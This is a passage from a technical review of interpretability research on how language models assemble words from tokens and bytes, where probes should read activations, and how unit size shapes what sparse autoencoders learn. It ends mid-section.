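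They use erasure to search for multi-token items that the model stores as wholes. Their score compares the probes' predictions at layer 1 with those at layer 9. A stretch of text scores high if, by layer 9, the probes have become worse at identifying its last token and at recovering earlier tokens in the stretch from later positions. The score drops if the probes also become worse at recovering tokens from before the stretch, which makes the method less likely to pick only the end of a longer item. A program then divides each document into the highest-scoring stretches that don't overlap. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the top three were "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass".

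From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. Multi-token words and names made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 list but only 5% of the Llama 3 list. Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary four times as large, so more words are single tokens, and the Llama 3 list includes longer phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". The method is weak at segmenting text, finding fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure is also measured with linear probes, and the model may keep a token's identity in a form that these probes can't detect.

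Even so, the result means in practice that a probe for individual tokens can fail at the position where a probe for the whole word does best.

### Which layers do the work?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the rebuilding of split words to particular parts of Llama 2 7B. They ran each word twice, once as its usual single token and once split in two, and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors near the end of the network. A high similarity means that the model has rebuilt the word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the unsplit word's 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

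Their example of a failure is "advanced". The model makes nearly the same predictions when the word is split into "ad" and "vanced" as when it is whole, but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word ("draft", "diet"). The second split is much closer to what a linguist would choose, so a boundary that respects morphemes can be harder for a model to repair.

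To separate the contributions of the two pieces, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of words that share one piece. "Poor" split as "po" and "or" works, with a similarity of 0.91, while "error" split as "err" and "or" fails, with 0.48. They then copied one activation at a time from the successful run into the failed one, a method called activation patching (unrelated to the patches of byte-level models). If the copied activation encodes the word, the failed run should then represent "poor".

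| Pair | Shared piece | Gap closed by copying the attention output | Gap closed by copying the feedforward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | The last | 53% | At most 28%, one layer later |
| "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | The first | 1% | 53% |

Apart from the 28%, these figures are for layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). They are averages over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. When the last piece is the same, the difference has to come from the first piece, and attention brings it in. When the first piece is the same, attention brings in nearly the same information in both runs, and the feedforward part determines whether the pieces combine. The same edit closed only 6.2% of the gap on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", versus 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure, so attention in this layer does something more specific than pass along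 the previous word.

Words split into more pieces take more layers. Copying the full activation closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first to the last. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. Models that encode position with rotary embeddings, which are based on the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. A layer late enough for reading whole words in one model may therefore be too early in another.

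The two studies disagree about how the feedforward part works. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because scaling the feedforward output up from zero to its normal strength restored the word smoothly. That is weak evidence, since adding more and more of a retrieved vector would also produce a smooth change. Busigin and Pinter's study also covers only English words that have their own token. It leaves out rare words and names, which a model most often has to assemble, because they have no single-token version to compare against.

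### Can a model rebuild words from single characters?

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave tokenized models a more extreme version of the same task by splitting the questions into single characters. At each character and layer, they listed the five vocabulary entries that best matched the activation. The recovery score is the share of the question's usual tokens that appear on at least one of these lists. The results below are for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and each model's score comes from its best layer.

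| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Yang and colleagues then removed each recovered token's direction from the activations at its characters. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started the removal in early layers, but hardly at all when they started it in late layers, after the model had presumably used the words. Preventing a token's characters from attending to one another in the first five layers also lowered recovery.

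They conclude that word recovery is a necessary step. That is hard to accept in full, because Qwen keeps almost all its accuracy with about half the tokens recovered. Qwen may work partly without whole tokens, or the method may miss some of them. The method found 86% of two-character tokens in Qwen but only 39% of those with five or more characters. Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen but loses far more accuracy, so the recovery score does not predict which model family will lose less accuracy. Within the Qwen family, however, recovery in early layers increases with model size, and the accuracy loss shrinks from 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion.

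These models were all trained on tokens, so they could reuse the whole-token representations they had learned, but a model trained only on bytes has no token vocabulary to draw on.

### Do byte models build larger units?

Wang and colleagues looked for units larger than bytes in their 1-billion-parameter byte model, which has no patches. They asked it to copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. While the model wrote several bytes in a row, attention in its middle layers kept returning to the same few positions in the original string, mostly near the ends of words. This suggests that those positions collect information about the letters before them.

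To test the idea, they replaced the separate vectors in each short span with their mean for a block of layers, then restored the full sequence, all without retraining the model. This cut the number of positions in those layers to about a quarter. When they averaged in layers 21 to 27 of 28, performance on several tasks stayed close to normal. Averaging in early layers reduced performance much more.

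This is good evidence that the later layers can work with larger pieces, but it doesn't identify the model's own units. A separate small model chose the spans, using BLT's entropy method. Some of the grouping comes from the design, because each byte's input includes vectors for the short sequences of bytes around it. Averaging badly harmed a tokenized model at almost every depth, and Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the ability is specific to the byte model. But a token already covers about four bytes, so averaging four tokens would often merge several words.

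Grouping bytes into larger units hurts performance when the task concerns letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) found that models that process every byte throughout are consistently better at manipulating characters than models that compress bytes into words and expand them again. They attribute the advantage mainly to attention between bytes. A researcher studying spelling should therefore read activations at the bytes, even if the model does most of its computation on patches.

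### What if there is no boundary where the model needs one?

A tokenized model runs every layer at each token, so it can assemble a word at the word's last token. BLT runs its main network only once per patch, so its patch boundaries also determine where it can do most of its computation. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) shows how much this matters for arithmetic.

The test uses worked solutions to school maths problems. After "16 - 3 - 4 =", the next byte is almost certainly a digit. Even if BLT's small entropy model assigns all ten digits equal probability, the entropy is only $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. When patches may start at just 10% of bytes, the threshold is about 3.36 bits, so the entropy rule usually places no boundary before the digit. It may place one before an ordinary word instead, because the word's first letter can be less predictable.

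Vera Zúñiga moved the boundaries in BLT-1B, a public 1-billion-parameter version, without changing its weights. The 294 problems contain 796 computed results.

| Boundary rule | Results at which a patch starts | Results exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| BLT-1B's usual threshold (25.5% of bytes) | 79% | 76.8% |
| Entropy, 10% budget | 16% | 19.0% |
| After each equals sign, then entropy, 10% budget | 100% | 51.8% |
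| Entropy plus boundary dependence, 10% budget | 100% | 67.1% |

A boundary after the equals sign lets the main network process the complete sum before the decoder writes the first digit. Without that boundary, the decoder has to use the main network's output for an earlier patch, which may not include the last number in the sum.

The last row uses boundary dependence, which measures how much the model's predictions suffer when it has fewer boundaries. Vera Zúñiga ran BLT-1B on 400 training problems with its usual boundaries and again with the 10% entropy rule. If $\ell_i$ is the model's loss at byte $i$, the dependence at position $t$ is the average rise over four bytes:

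$$d_t = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\left(\ell^{\,10\%}_{t+k} - \ell^{\,\text{usual}}_{t+k}\right)$$

A table stores the average of $d_t$ for each pair of bytes that can come before $t$. After an equals sign, the average rise is 0.88 nats (1.27 bits), compared with 0.13 nats overall. When BLT-1B reads new text, the rule looks up the average for the two preceding bytes, puts it and the entropy on the same scale, and adds them. This doesn't require anyone to label the computed results.

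This measure is useful for choosing a unit of analysis because it depends on what the model uses instead of what a linguist would recognise. The follow-up, *When the next byte's type is fixed*, estimates the value of a patch boundary for several kinds of text by adding and removing boundaries at a 10% budget. A boundary saves 3.13 bits at the start of a computed result, 1.73 bits at a new word and 0.59 bits at a repeated word. At the second occurrence of a random four-digit number, which a person would see as an obvious unit, a boundary adds 1.33 bits and reduces the share of numbers that BLT-1B copies exactly from 70.3% to 26.3%.

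The finding has a narrow scope. Vera Zúñiga scored every result with the correct preceding text supplied, because BLT-1B solves only about 2% of these problems by itself. A 10% budget is also far from the one BLT-1B trained with. Training small additional sets of weights for the tight budget raised accuracy to 32.9% with the entropy rule and 72.7% with the combined rule, so this training did not close the gap. A larger budget closes most of it. On another 915 problems, the entropy rule covered 14% of computed values at a budget of 10% and 89% at 20%. Writing "is" instead of the equals sign also raised coverage of the values after it from 18.9% to 65.7%, because a digit was no longer nearly certain to follow.

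The dependence table is also tied to its format. Used alone at a 10% budget, it got only 4.8% of final answers right, because those answers follow the words "The final answer is" rather than an arithmetic symbol. It covered none of the values in program traces.

These results complicate Haltiuk's proposal that a byte-level model's boundaries and abilities can change almost independently. In BLT-1B, moving boundaries alone changed accuracy by more than 30 points, and a large difference remained after retraining. The proposal might still hold for models with enough patches, or for changes that leave a boundary wherever the main network needs one.

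### Where should a probe read?

The best place to start looking for a word's identity or meaning is its last position. In a left-to-right model, no earlier position has access to the whole word, which is probably why Kaplan and colleagues' classifier did so much better at the last one. The layer matters as much as the position. In Llama 2 7B, a probe at layer 0 would mostly read the word's last piece, while one at layer 6 or later could read the whole word. For letters or individual tokens, early layers are safer because later layers may erase that information.

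Reading at a word's last character has a weakness, because the text so far may not show that the word has ended. Hahn and Baroni give the German example "Baum" ("tree"), which could continue as "Baumwolle" ("cotton"), a noun of a different gender, so the gender is still undetermined at the "m". They solved this in their tests of grammatical gender by putting full stops around each phrase. A probe could likewise read at the character after the word, which shows that the word has ended, but the activation there also represents that character and the prediction of what follows. Reading at both positions would show whether the choice affects the result.

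Reading at the model's own boundaries is the natural choice for studying what its main network works with. In BLT and Bolmo, a researcher interested in "cats" should use the patch that contains its final "s", even if that patch also contains part of the next word. H-Net takes each patch's vector from its first byte, so there the researcher should use the first patch that starts after "cats". A probe that used only patch starts would leave out any result where the model started no patch, which was 84% of the computed results for BLT-1B at a 10% budget.

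Boundary positions can also reveal part of what a probe is meant to predict, because Minixhofer and colleagues let Bolmo use the next byte to place boundaries in prompts, though not in generated text. A probe that reads only at boundaries in prompts and predicts whether a space comes next could score well because the boundary rule has already selected positions before spaces. The researcher should also test the probe on generated text and compare it with a rule that always guesses the most common next byte at a boundary.

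Averaging vectors over a span suits properties of the whole span, such as the topic of a sentence. It is riskier for words, because it mixes the vector for the completed word with vectors from positions where the word was still incomplete.

Kaplan and colleagues made a partial comparison by adding multi-token words to Llama 2's vocabulary as single tokens. They represented each word with either the vector the model had built at its last token or the average of its tokens' stored input vectors. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly with the first method and 21.1% with the second, compared with 53.5% with its original vocabulary. The gap was smaller on English, where the two methods scored 51.9% and 47.3%. However, the averaged vectors come from before the first layer, so these results show what goes wrong without detokenization. Wang and colleagues' results suggest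 that averaging late in a byte model loses much less.

### How can a researcher tell what the probe has learned?

A probe can succeed by detecting something other than the intended property, such as length. Plurals are usually longer than singulars, and vectors averaged over longer spans tend to have smaller magnitudes because differing vectors partly cancel. A probe for plurals might therefore detect only length. Hahn and Baroni drew their singular and plural German nouns from the same length distribution to prevent this.

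A probe can also score well by memorising words. If "cats" occurs in both the training and the test data, the probe can memorise that this word is plural. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether the model would rebuild a split word, and they put all the splits of a given word in either the training data or the test data, never both. The probe's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. With shuffled labels it scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about what guessing would give.

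A probe tested on new words can still rely on spelling they share with its training words. Hahn and Baroni therefore trained a probe to tell nouns from verbs using words with the same ending, such as German "Westen" ("west") and "stehen" ("to stand"). As a baseline, they also ran the probe on a network trained only to reproduce isolated words, which gave it information about spelling but not about how words are used. In German, the probe's accuracy was 65.1% on the baseline and 89.0% on the language model, compared with 82.8% and 95.0% in Italian. Without the baseline, the Italian result would look like the stronger evidence, although spelling accounts for more of it.

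Finally, a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) raises this concern and mentions the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced to address it. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The less accurate the probe is on random labels, the more we can learn about the model from its accuracy on the real ones. Small training sets also limit memorisation, and Hahn and Baroni used only 20 words to train their noun and verb probe.

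A small hypothetical study of grammatical number in a byte-level model could combine these controls. The researcher puts nouns into the sentence "I saw the ___.", which allows both singulars and plurals. The training set has 100 plurals that end in "s", such as "cats", and 100 singulars that don't, such as "bird", matched in length. One test set has 40 new nouns of the same kinds. The other has 20 singulars that end in "s", such as "lens", and 20 plurals that don't, such as "mice". No noun in the training set appears in either test set, in either its singular or plural form.

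| What the probe reads | Ordinary nouns correct, of 40 | Misleading nouns correct, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bytes and patches | 21 | 20 |
| Last three letters | 39 | 2 |
| Last byte, model before training | 38 | 3 |
| Last byte, trained model | 39 | 31 |
| Patch that contains the last byte | 37 | 28 |
| Average over the word's bytes | 38 | 18 |

On ordinary nouns, a probe on the last three letters does as well as one on any activation from the trained model, so a score of 39 there is not evidence that the activation encodes grammatical number. The misleading nouns help distinguish number from spelling, because a probe that relies on the final "s" gets nearly all of them wrong. A probe on the trained model's last byte gets 31 right, which spelling can't explain. With only 40 nouns, that score is uncertain by about five either way, so the study would not show that the last byte is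 better than the patch. The average does no better than guessing, probably because it mixes information about grammatical number and letters.

The control task needs its own data, because the probe has never seen the 80 test nouns above and could only guess their random labels. The researcher gives each noun a random label, places it in several sentences, and tests the probe on new sentences with the same nouns. If the probe gets most of these labels right, it can memorise nouns easily, and a simpler probe or a smaller training set would be safer.

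If the model is BLT, the researcher can also repeat the study with a different patch threshold. "Cats" might then share a patch with the word before it or start a new one. If the result at the last byte stays the same while the result at the patch changes, the finding is better reported for the word than for the patch.

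## How does the size of the unit change what a sparse autoencoder learns?

The vectors a sparse autoencoder trains on determine which features it has, so it is less flexible than a probe, which a researcher can read at a different place for each question. For example, "the cats sat quietly" gives 20 byte vectors or four word vectors, and these are different training data.

### How does training count units?

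SAE training adds up a separate loss for each unit. For $T$ units, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2+\alpha\|c_t\|_1\Big)$$

where $x_t$, $\hat{x}_t$ and $c_t$ are the activation, reconstruction and feature scores for unit $t$. Every unit counts equally, however much text it covers, and the same is true of SAEs with a fixed sparsity budget. The table applies this to the example with a budget of 32, treating the space before a word as part of the word.

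| Word | Bytes | Share of loss terms, byte units | Share of loss terms, word units | Activations allowed, byte units | Activations allowed, word units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 15% | 25% | 96 | 32 |
| cats | 5 | 25% | 25% | 160 | 32 |
| sat | 4 | 20% | 25% | 128 | 32 |
| quietly | 8 | 40% | 25% | 256 | 32 |
| Whole sentence | 20 | 100% | 100% | 640 | 128 |

In a text of four words and 20 bytes, "quietly" supplies 8 of the 20 loss terms at byte level and 1 of 4 at word level. Training on bytes therefore favours features that help reconstruct long words, while training on words gives "the" as much weight as "quietly". A unit's actual contribution also depends on its reconstruction error, because units with larger errors add more to the total loss.

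The byte-level SAE may not need five times as many activations. Wang and colleagues note that dividing a text more finely spreads the same information over more positions. In their byte model, prediction loss is close to zero at many bytes and high mainly near the boundaries of the local groups that the model forms. Dividing the word-level budget evenly among the bytes would give each byte 6.4 features.

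A budget of 6.4 per byte would probably be too small, because an activation also describes earlier text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) could rebuild up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation from the activations of the 500 tokens before it, though that many vectors would account for part of almost any activation. An SAE has to describe this context again at every unit. The right budget for a byte therefore lies between 6.4 and 32, and the objective doesn't determine where.

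Lubana and colleagues also show that the sum in the objective assumes the features at one position are independent of those at the next, because adding losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities. It also assumes that the number of features an activation needs stays about the same throughout a text. But in the two language models they examined, the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation rose steadily with its position. They prove that if the limit on active features is too low for the activations, some nearly identical activations must get different sets of active features, even when the SAE reconstructs them well.

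A penalty can also make a steady property look unsteady. Suppose a feature direction has length 1 and is present in an activation with strength $a$, and no other feature overlaps with it. The score that minimises $(a-c)^2+\alpha c$ is

$$c=\max\left(0,\;a-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)$$

With $\alpha=1$, strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 at three neighbouring bytes become scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.2. A feature for text about cats would seem to switch off in the middle of a word, although the subject hasn't changed. Because the SAE sets each score separately, smaller units create more places where this can happen.

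### Why do small units favour particular strings?

An SAE lowers its average error most by reconstructing common inputs well, and short strings are far more common than long ones. "Ly" occurs more often than "quietly", which occurs more often than "sat quietly". If an activation mostly reflects the last few units, each common string produces thousands of similar vectors, so the SAE can lower its average error by reserving a feature for that string.

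Dooms and Wilhelm (*Tokenized SAEs*, 2025) found this pattern in Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, the source of the "quietly" feature. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In GPT-2, the last three tokens are generally enough to approximate an activation, even in late layers. A minority of features in layer 8 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 60 features from a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that all respond to the word "the".

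Dooms and Wilhelm freed features for other uses by adding a lookup table with one vector per token. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so the features only have to reconstruct what the token alone does not. These SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality, and fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token. Blind ratings of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), rose from an average of 1.7 to 3.0 for a top-$k$ SAE. The sample is small, but the change is large and in the expected direction.

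Bytes could make the problem worse, depending on how much text the model's activations reflect. At the example's average of five bytes per token, three tokens cover 15 bytes, while three bytes often cover less than a word. If a byte model's activations mostly reflected the last three positions, its SAE would learn letter sequences. If they reflected about as much text as three tokens cover, many features would still respond to words. BLT makes short strings especially easy for an SAE to find, because its byte vectors include lookup entries for the last three to eight bytes. A lookup table for single bytes would have only 256 entries and would explain little of this. A table for longer strings would be more useful, and Dooms and Wilhelm suggest a similar extension for tokens.

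Small units could also change how two familiar SAE problems look. One is feature splitting, in which several narrow features together represent what one broader feature would. Dooms and Wilhelm found that each feature responds to fewer tokens as the dictionary grows. In a byte-level SAE, the activation changes as each letter arrives, so one feature for "quietly" might split into features for "qui", "quiet" and "quietly", each of which would look like a precise finding about spelling.

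In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead. Suppose an activation contains an "adverb" direction and a "quietly" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, their scores add up to 2. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a score of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and counts as one active feature instead of two. Training for sparsity therefore favours merging them, and the "adverb" feature then fails to activate on "quietly". With bytes, the merged feature might activate only at the final "y", where the whole word is known. The "adverb" feature would then be active at the "l" but not at the "y", which a labeller could easily mistake for a spelling rule.

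### Does averaging over longer units help?

A researcher can average the byte vectors in each patch and train the SAE on the results. Suppose each byte vector consists of a part that the whole patch shares and a detail specific to its position:

$$x_i=m+e_i,\qquad \bar{x}=m+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

If the details are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their contribution to the average over $n$ bytes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. An eight-byte patch therefore keeps one eighth of the detail variance of a one-byte patch. A dictionary trained on both needs features for details to reconstruct the short patches and features for shared content to reconstruct the long ones. Short patches also vary more overall, so their errors can dominate training.

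Neighbouring activations are not independent, however, because attention gives them much of the same context. If every pair of details has correlation $\rho$, the variance in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

The table uses invented variances of 1 for the shared part and 4 for the detail at each byte.

| Bytes in the patch | Detail variance, independent | Shared part's portion of the total | Detail variance, $\rho=0.5$ | Shared part's portion of the total |
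|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 20% | 4.00 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 43% | 2.67 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 67% | 2.25 | 31% |

When the correlation is 0.5, the averages for three-byte and eight-byte patches are much more alike. The effect of patch length therefore depends on how quickly correlations fade with distance, which researchers can measure before training an SAE.

Wang and colleagues observed a related effect in prediction losses. Their byte model's losses are more often near zero than a tokenized model's, and also more often very high. Averaging the byte losses over the bytes in each token removed most of this difference. The result shows that changing the unit alone can alter a distribution considerably, though it concerns losses rather than activations.

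The argument about averages applies only loosely to the patch vectors in byte-level models. BLT's encoder combines bytes by cross-attention, as Akylzhanov describes, so it gives each byte a learned weight $w_i$. If the weights add up to 1, independent details keep a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which is close to $\sigma^2$ when one byte gets nearly all the weight. H-Net and Bolmo pass on the vector from a single byte without averaging. In BLT, patch length also depends on how predictable the text is, so a difference between features on short and long patches could come from either the length or the predictability.

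### How can an SAE handle unequal units?

The simplest precaution is to train a separate dictionary for each place where the researcher reads activations. For a text of $N$ bytes, BLT has $N$ byte vectors and, according to Kallini and colleagues, about $N/4$ patch vectors. Byte and patch vectors usually have different widths, so one encoder matrix could not take both. Separate dictionaries also prevent byte vectors from outnumbering patch vectors four to one in training, but they don't correct for differences in patch length.

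Weighting the loss can correct for those differences. If training multiplies each patch's loss by its number of bytes, "quietly" gets 40% of the weight even when the unit is the word. Dividing each byte's loss by the length of its word gives every word 25%. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants the features to describe the text evenly by length or evenly by word. In BLT, weighting by length would favour predictable stretches, which may be the least interesting.

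The feature budget needs its own rule. Six features per byte, for example, would give "the" 18, "cats" 30, "sat" 24 and "quietly" 48. This assumes that longer units contain more to describe, which is doubtful when a patch is long because it is predictable. BatchTopK, a common SAE design, avoids a length rule by keeping the highest scores across a batch of units. The budget is then an average, which a unit with many strong features can exceed.

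Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set the budget by content. They asked a language model to rate the complexity of long passages from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at a passage's last token. The probe's prediction $r$ sets the budget:

$$k=20+\frac{300}{1+e^{-6(r/10-0.5)}}$$

This gives 34 features for a rating of 0, 170 for a rating of 5 and 306 for a rating of 10. In tests on eight language models, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other SAE designs with the same number of active features.

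Yao and colleagues credit the adaptive budget for the SAE's advantage, but their tests on Gemma 2 2B suggest that it contributes little. The SAE explained 73.8% of the variance with a flatter curve, where budgets ranged from 143 to 225, and 74.2% with a steep one, where they ranged from 58 to 315. The steep curve also had a higher average budget. Something else in the training may account for much of the advantage. In a check on Gemma 2 9B, the average budget rose only from 267 at the tenth token to 290 at the thousandth, which suggests that the rule barely responds to the length of the preceding text. The ratings describe whole passages, so a study of patches would need new ones.

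At the other extreme, Pochinkov and Darmawan's *SONAR SAEs* uses 64 features for the single vector that represents a whole sentence. An SAE with 20 features per token would use that many in just over three tokens.

### Can features last longer than the unit?

Bhalla and colleagues keep the token as the unit but train some features to persist from one token to the next. They reason that the topic of a text changes slowly, while grammar and word choice change at almost every token. They therefore reserve 20% of the features in their Temporal SAE for high-level properties and the other 80% for local ones.

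Two reconstruction losses separate the groups. One requires the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other applies to all the features together, so the local ones learn what is left over. This much comes from an earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues add a contrastive loss for the high-level features. Training takes $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts and compares their high-level scores. For pair $i$, the loss is

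$$\ell_i=\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,q_{ij}-q_{ii}}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the scores of the later token in pair $i$ and those of the earlier token in pair $j$. The full loss averages $\ell_i$ over all the pairs and adds the same quantity with the two tokens' roles reversed. The loss is low when a token's scores resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. With two pairs, $\ell_i$ is 0.37 if the token's similarity is 0.9 to its neighbour and 0.1 to the token from the other text. If the features are constant everywhere, both similarities are 1 and $\ell_i$ is 0.69, so the SAE can't minimize the loss that way.

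Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. The table gives the Gemma results. Roughness is the largest change in a feature's score between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged over features and texts.

| Measure | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
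| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Roughness, high-level features | 0.10 | 0.15 | no such group |
| Roughness, local features | 0.15 | 0.12 | no such group |
| Roughness, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The contrastive loss barely worsens reconstruction. It also leaves the dictionary as a whole about as rough as before, so its main effect is to sort slow and fast features into separate groups. The labels are no more accurate than those of the other SAEs.

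Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on SAE features from the last 20 tokens of exam questions to predict each token's part of speech, the subject of the question and which question the token came from. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than the other SAEs on the subject and the question, with little or no loss on parts of speech. Recognising the question is close to what the contrastive loss rewards, so the subject is the better test. Replacing the contrastive loss on Pythia with a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question.

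The distance between the paired tokens also affects what the autoencoder learns. Choosing the partner at random from roughly the previous 25 tokens raised accuracy on the question by 11 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. A researcher can therefore adjust how long features last by changing this distance, without changing the unit.

Steering is a more practical test. Bhalla and colleagues raised one feature's score while Gemma generated text, and a language model graded the output for coherence and the intended topic. Over 30 features, Temporal SAEs gave the best trade-off between the two. At a very high setting, a feature for medical case reports still produced a readable report about a smoker's chest X-ray, while the Matryoshka SAE's closest matching feature produced a long run of digits.

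When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages together, some Temporal SAE features from an earlier passage stayed active in a later one. They suggest that the model itself retains the old context, but features trained to persist might also be slow to switch off. These features are therefore a poor guide to where a passage ends. Temporal SAEs did not reduce absorption either, as the average share of absorbed cases was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues write that Temporal SAEs had fewer split features, but their figures are 2.19 for Temporal SAEs and 1.96 for Matryoshka SAEs, a difference well within the variation they report.

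Byte-level models would need a different pairing. The example sentence has 19 pairs of neighbouring bytes, and 16 have both bytes in the same word. Features for individual words could therefore largely satisfy a contrastive loss on neighbouring bytes, and they would then fill the group meant for topics. Pairing bytes from different words, or bytes up to about 100 positions apart, would be closer to what Bhalla and colleagues did with tokens.

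Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis also keeps single positions as the unit. It uses attention over earlier activations to predict part of the current one and applies the sparsity budget only to the remainder, so the features don't have to encode the same context again at every position. This could suit byte-level models particularly well, since so much of each byte's activation is probably context.

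### Has anyone tested this on a byte-level language model?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an SAE trained on BLT, H-Net or Bolmo, so the case for training on patches is inferred from the SAE objective and from results on tokens. Researchers have trained SAEs on averaged spans in tokenized models, but they chose the span boundaries themselves.

The nearest published cases use DNA, which some models read one nucleotide (a single letter of the genetic code) at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) describes an SAE for one such model, HyenaDNA. The SAE was trained on activations shuffled so that neighbours rarely appeared in the same batch. Shuffling reduces the influence of any one sequence but also removes the order that Temporal SAEs rely on.

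An SAE for a larger DNA model, Evo 2, has a feature that tracks prophages, long stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, found that the feature marks them cleanly in some genomes but is noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After a clustering step, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, close to the 0.680 of a classifier trained for the task. An SAE can evidently learn a feature for a long region from very small units. This result may not carry over to text, because DNA has no words or spaces.

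Researchers could run the missing experiment now. Minixhofer and colleagues have openly released Bolmo in two sizes, so researchers could easily compare an SAE trained on its patches with one trained on the tokens of the original Olmo model. *H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models* offers 31 H-Nets that were trained on the same data with the same amount of compute and differ only in the objective for placing boundaries. Training an SAE the same way on each would show how the choice of boundaries affects the features, at least in models with 22.5 million parameters.

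## Do features learned over longer spans describe the text better?

Nobody has compared SAE features for bytes with features for patches, but three studies from 2026 compare features for single tokens with features for longer spans. They train SAEs on conversation turns, on chunks of ordinary text and on steps of reasoning. All three use models with tokenizers, and most of their spans are far longer than a patch.

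### Averaging over a conversation turn

An SAE that encodes every token produces more feature activations as a conversation gets longer, so a researcher who wants to describe a whole reply has to combine thousands of them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average first instead. For a turn (one message from the user or the assistant) of $n$ tokens, they take the mean of the activations $x_t$ at one layer and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

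$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_t$$

They used Qwen2.5 7B, an open chat model, and a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Their SAE has 32,768 features and a budget of 128 activations per turn. The SAE they compare it with is the same size but has a budget of 128 activations per token. An average turn has about 168 tokens, so the per-token SAE can use more than 21,000 activations on it.

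As with averages over a patch, local details fade while whatever the whole turn shares remains. If the word "wait" adds a direction with strength 8 at one token of a 128-token turn, for example, its strength in the average is only 0.06. (Attention may spread some information about "wait" to later tokens, so in practice more of it would survive.)

The table gives each SAE's squared error divided by the squared length of the activations. An SAE that always returned zeros would score 1.

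| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

Each of the first two SAEs does badly on the other's input, and the turn-averaged one does especially badly on single tokens. Researchers therefore can't expect reliable features from feeding averages to an existing per-token SAE. The type of turn used in training also matters. At layer 21, an SAE trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.272 on user turns, compared with 0.101 for one trained on both.

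The nested SAE is a compromise. All its features together reconstruct each token, and half of them must also reconstruct the turn average by themselves:

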